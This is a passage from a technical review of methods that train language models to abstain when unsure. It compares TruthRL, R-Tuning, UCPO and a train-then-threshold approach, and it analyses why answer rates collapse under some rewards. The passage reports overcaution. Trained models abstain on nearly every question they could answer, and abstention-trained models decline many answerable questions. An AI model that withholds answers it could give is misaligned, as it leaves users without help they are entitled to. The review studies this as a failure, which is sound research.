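TruthRL was no better at selecting which questions to decline than semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of sampled answers varies. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers. Feng and colleagues similarly found that SelectiveNet's gains came from its classifier.

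Raw log-probability, averaged over the tokens of the final answer, was the weakest score at 59.5%, little better than withholding answers at random. The formula implies that the starting models got about 55% of the questions wrong on average, so random withholding would score about 55%. Log-probability probably did poorly because these models reason before answering, so the answer's tokens get high probabilities even when the reasoning is wrong, as with the verdicts of language-model judges. Beating raw log-probability in this setting is therefore weak evidence about short answers that a model gives directly, where Stacey and colleagues found sequence probability much more informative.

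### Training for accuracy and then thresholding

If abstention training helps mainly through better answers, a developer could train for accuracy alone and use a threshold to decide when to abstain. Zhang, Wang and colleagues call this TAPS (Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select). They rewarded correct answers with +1 and everything else with −1, then fitted a linear probe to the trained model's last-layer activations. The table gives the average risk, in percent, at each abstention-trained model's coverage.

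| Abstention-trained method | Its own risk | Starting model with probe | Accuracy-trained model with probe | Accuracy-trained model with semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0 | 24.8 | 20.9 | 22.8 |
| TruthRL, abstention reward +0.5 | 28.1 | 31.5 | 26.0 | 27.5 |
| TruthRL, abstention reward 0 | 26.9 | 31.5 | 26.0 | 27.4 |
| TruthRL, abstention reward −0.5 | 27.3 | 31.2 | 25.9 | 27.0 |
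| UCPO | 32.0 | 26.1 | 22.6 | 25.5 |

With the probe, TAPS had a mean risk 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning's and 9.4 points lower than UCPO's. The starting model with a probe also had lower risk than both. Compared with TruthRL, TAPS's mean risk was 1.5 points lower, and TAPS did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. These comparisons are not independent, because they use three versions of TruthRL on the same nine pairs of model and dataset. The mean advantage also comes from Qwen3 8B, where TAPS's risk was 5.05 points lower. On the other two models, it was 0.3 points higher on average. These results suggest that TAPS roughly matches TruthRL while letting the operator choose the coverage.

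Accuracy training raised the share of right answers by 2.4 to 5.9 points, but it often damaged the model's own confidence signals, especially on Llama. The probe avoided this damage because Zhang, Wang and colleagues refitted it after training. They also added a probe to TruthRL, and the combination sometimes beat TAPS at low coverage. The added probe can only withhold more answers, so it cannot recover the ones that TruthRL never gave.

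None of these tests involves a change of domain because, according to the paper's appendix, each model was trained and tested on questions from the same dataset, which also supplied the probe's training data. Probes usually lose much of their ranking ability on unfamiliar questions, so the 1.5-point lead may disappear in a new domain. The version with semantic entropy avoids this problem because it has no probe, but it beat TruthRL by only 0.17 points even on familiar questions.

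### Why answer rates collapse

Retraining with a different abstention reward is a poor way to choose coverage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained separate TruthRL models with abstention rewards from −1 to 0. At −1, where abstaining earns no more than an error, the models answered nearly everything. At −0.9, coverage dropped sharply, and raising the reward further barely changed it.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, offer a mathematical explanation for the most extreme form of over-abstention, in which a model stops answering questions it can answer. They consider rewards of +1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A rational agent would answer when its chance of being right exceeds λ / (1 + λ), which is 0.5 for λ = 1 and 0.82 for λ = 4.5.

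If a model answers with probability a, the training signal that changes a is proportional to a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when a is 0.5 but about 0.01 when a is 0.01. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, to pull the model back from extremes. Che and colleagues prove that this pull contains the same factor, so both the pull and the reward signal almost vanish once the model almost never answers.

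A mixture of easy and hard questions can push the model to abstain on everything. Suppose λ is 4.5, and the model has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and 20% on the rest. Answering an easy question scores 0.9 − 4.5 × 0.1 = 0.45 on average, and answering a hard one scores 0.2 − 4.5 × 0.8 = −3.4. The best policy is to answer only the easy half, but answering everything loses about 1.5 points per question. Because the questions share the model's parameters, training that discourages answers to hard questions also discourages answers to easy ones. In a simulation with these accuracies, the trained model answered nothing, although the best policy covered up to 46.9% of the questions.

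Che and colleagues saw the same collapse in Qwen2.5 1.5B. On 500 trivia questions that the model could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control that removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. A 7B model, trained once, also collapsed within ten steps but recovered after more than 6,000.

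The usual way of normalizing rewards can also erase the size of the penalty for a wrong answer. Methods such as TruthRL's divide each response's reward by the spread of rewards in its group. Suppose seven of eight responses abstain and the eighth gives a wrong answer. After normalization, the wrong answer scores −2.65 whether the penalty was 1 or 9, and a right answer in its place would score +2.65. The model then learns to answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong, even if the developer set the penalty at 9 so that it would answer only when at least 90% certain.

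Che and colleagues propose training the model to answer every question and report a confidence, with one reward for correctness and another for accurate confidence. The operator then applies a threshold to that confidence. In the 1.5B model, this raised coverage from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. Like TAPS, the method keeps abstention out of training.

The experiments are limited because Che and colleagues chose a mixture of questions on which answering everything would lose points, and the model had to choose between answering and refusing in its first token. They did not test refusals in free text. They suggest that TruthRL avoids collapse because it uses λ = 1 and because its training data probably do not penalize answering everything. The second reason is doubtful. On the test questions from TruthRL's training source, without retrieved documents, the starting Llama model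 gave more wrong answers (44.5%) than right ones (40.1%), yet TruthRL answered 55% of them.

### Abstention training on unfamiliar domains

The R-Tuning paper includes the most direct comparison with raw probability under a change of domain. Zhang, Diao and colleagues trained on half of the subject groups in ParaRel, a set of simple factual questions, and tested on the other half. They did the same with the exam questions in MMLU. In a third experiment, they trained on five datasets and tested on HaluEval, where each question comes with a background passage.

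The baseline is the same starting model after ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers, with its answers ranked by the probability it gives them. The measure is average precision, where higher is better. At each correct answer in the ranking, the accuracy of all answers accepted up to that point is calculated, and average precision is the mean of these accuracies.

| Unfamiliar test data | Model size | R-Tuning | Raw probability |
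|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, new subject groups | 3B | 69.4 | 68.4 |
| ParaRel, new subject groups | 7B | 74.6 | 78.1 |
| ParaRel, new subject groups | 13B | 77.3 | 64.1 |
| MMLU, new subjects | 3B | 24.8 | 26.1 |
| MMLU, new subjects | 7B | 68.7 | 66.4 |
| MMLU, new subjects | 13B | 77.4 | 67.4 |
| HaluEval | 3B | 73.9 | 72.1 |
| HaluEval | 7B | 77.2 | 76.2 |
| HaluEval | 13B | 80.4 | 75.7 |

R-Tuning beat raw probability in seven of nine comparisons, but the large gains were all on the 13B model. On ParaRel, part of its lead at 13B is due to the baseline doing much worse at that size than at 7B. On the two smaller models, raw probability did better in two of the four comparisons on ParaRel and MMLU. The two methods also produce different models, so average precision, like AURC, reflects both how well a model ranks its answers by confidence and how accurate those answers are. Without a comparison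 at matched coverage, it's unclear how much of R-Tuning's lead comes from abstaining well.

The variant that refuses outright answered a smaller share of questions on new subjects, but its error rate still rose. On ParaRel, the 13B version answered 44% of familiar questions with a 13% error rate, and 30% of unfamiliar ones with a 24% error rate. This variant has no confidence threshold that an operator could raise to reduce those errors.

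TruthRL's results on unfamiliar questions are better. Wei and colleagues trained with it on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested on three other question sets. This table shows coverage and risk for Llama 3.1 8B without retrieved documents, calculated from the published shares of right and wrong answers. The last column gives the risk if a perfect confidence score were used to withhold the starting model's answers until coverage matched TruthRL's.

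| Test set | Starting model, coverage / risk | TruthRL, coverage / risk | Starting model with a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG (familiar) | 84.6% / 52.6% | 55.0% / 29.6% | 27.1% |
| Natural Questions | 93.1% / 52.8% | 74.7% / 41.4% | 41.2% |
| HotpotQA | 87.9% / 61.3% | 52.1% / 36.3% | 34.7% |
| MuSiQue (several reasoning steps) | 75.2% / 86.0% | 24.2% / 66.1% | 56.6% |

On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, TruthRL did almost as well as a perfect confidence threshold on the starting model, so it would almost certainly beat any real threshold. The gap was wider with Qwen2.5 7B, where the perfect threshold scored 51.5% on Natural Questions and TruthRL scored 42.9%.

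This doesn't settle whether learning to abstain was the cause. Wei and colleagues also trained Llama with the reward that treats abstentions as errors, and the retrained model answered 47.4% of Natural Questions correctly, compared with 43.9% for the starting model. Thresholding the retrained model's confidence at TruthRL's coverage would give a risk between 36.5%, if the confidence score separated right from wrong answers perfectly, and 52.6%, if the score were random. TruthRL's risk of 41.4% falls in that range, and Wei and colleagues did not run a thresholded baseline.

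The shift to these question sets is also mild, since all of them test factual knowledge. GSM8K is a larger shift, and there TruthRL abstained on only 2.7% of problems and got 12.7% wrong. Its errors fell by 3.6 points, and nearly half of that drop was matched by a rise in correct answers.

Zeng and colleagues trained UCPO on exam questions and tested it on GPQA-Diamond, a harder set of science questions. With Qwen3 8B, 67.7% of UCPO's answers were right, against 59.4% after ordinary accuracy training. If the paper's F1 score is the usual harmonic mean of precision and recall, UCPO answered about 71% of the questions and got 48% of all questions right, while the accuracy-trained model got 58% right. UCPO therefore made fewer errors but also gave fewer right answers. The baselines again include no probability threshold, so the results don't establish that this is a good trade.

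Other recent results are mixed. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to refuse unanswerable questions and explain what information is missing.

On Abstain-QA, a dataset outside its training data, the model refused more of the unanswerable questions than before, and its accuracy on the answerable ones barely changed. In another test, it improved most in mathematics, the subject closest to its training reward. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that supervised abstention training transfers poorly to new domains and that further fine-tuning can weaken the ability to abstain.

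*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) addresses the lack of a threshold by training a model to respond to a phrase at the end of the prompt. A cautious phrase makes it abstain more often, and an optimistic one makes it attempt more answers. After training on mathematics, the phrases still had this effect on unanswerable questions from subjects such as history, medicine and geography. An operator can therefore adjust this model's coverage, though less precisely than with a threshold. In one mathematics experiment, ordinary reinforcement learning again made a small model abstain on every problem, while with the new method it answered 42% of the problems, half of them correctly.

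*DeclineCraft* (2026) gives the clearest evidence of needless abstention. It tests models on 1,000 questions with retrieved documents, including three models that other groups had trained to abstain. The training made all three decline more unanswerable questions, but also more answerable ones. Trust-Align 3B, for example, declined 395 answerable questions. Other systems answered 65.7% of those correctly, compared with 68.5% of all the answerable questions, so the declined questions were about as hard for them as the rest. Before abstention training, the same model had answered 43.2% of the declined questions correctly. By the measure that Zhang, Wang and colleagues use, this means only about 57% of the withheld answers were wrong, well below the 84% that TruthRL reached on familiar questions.
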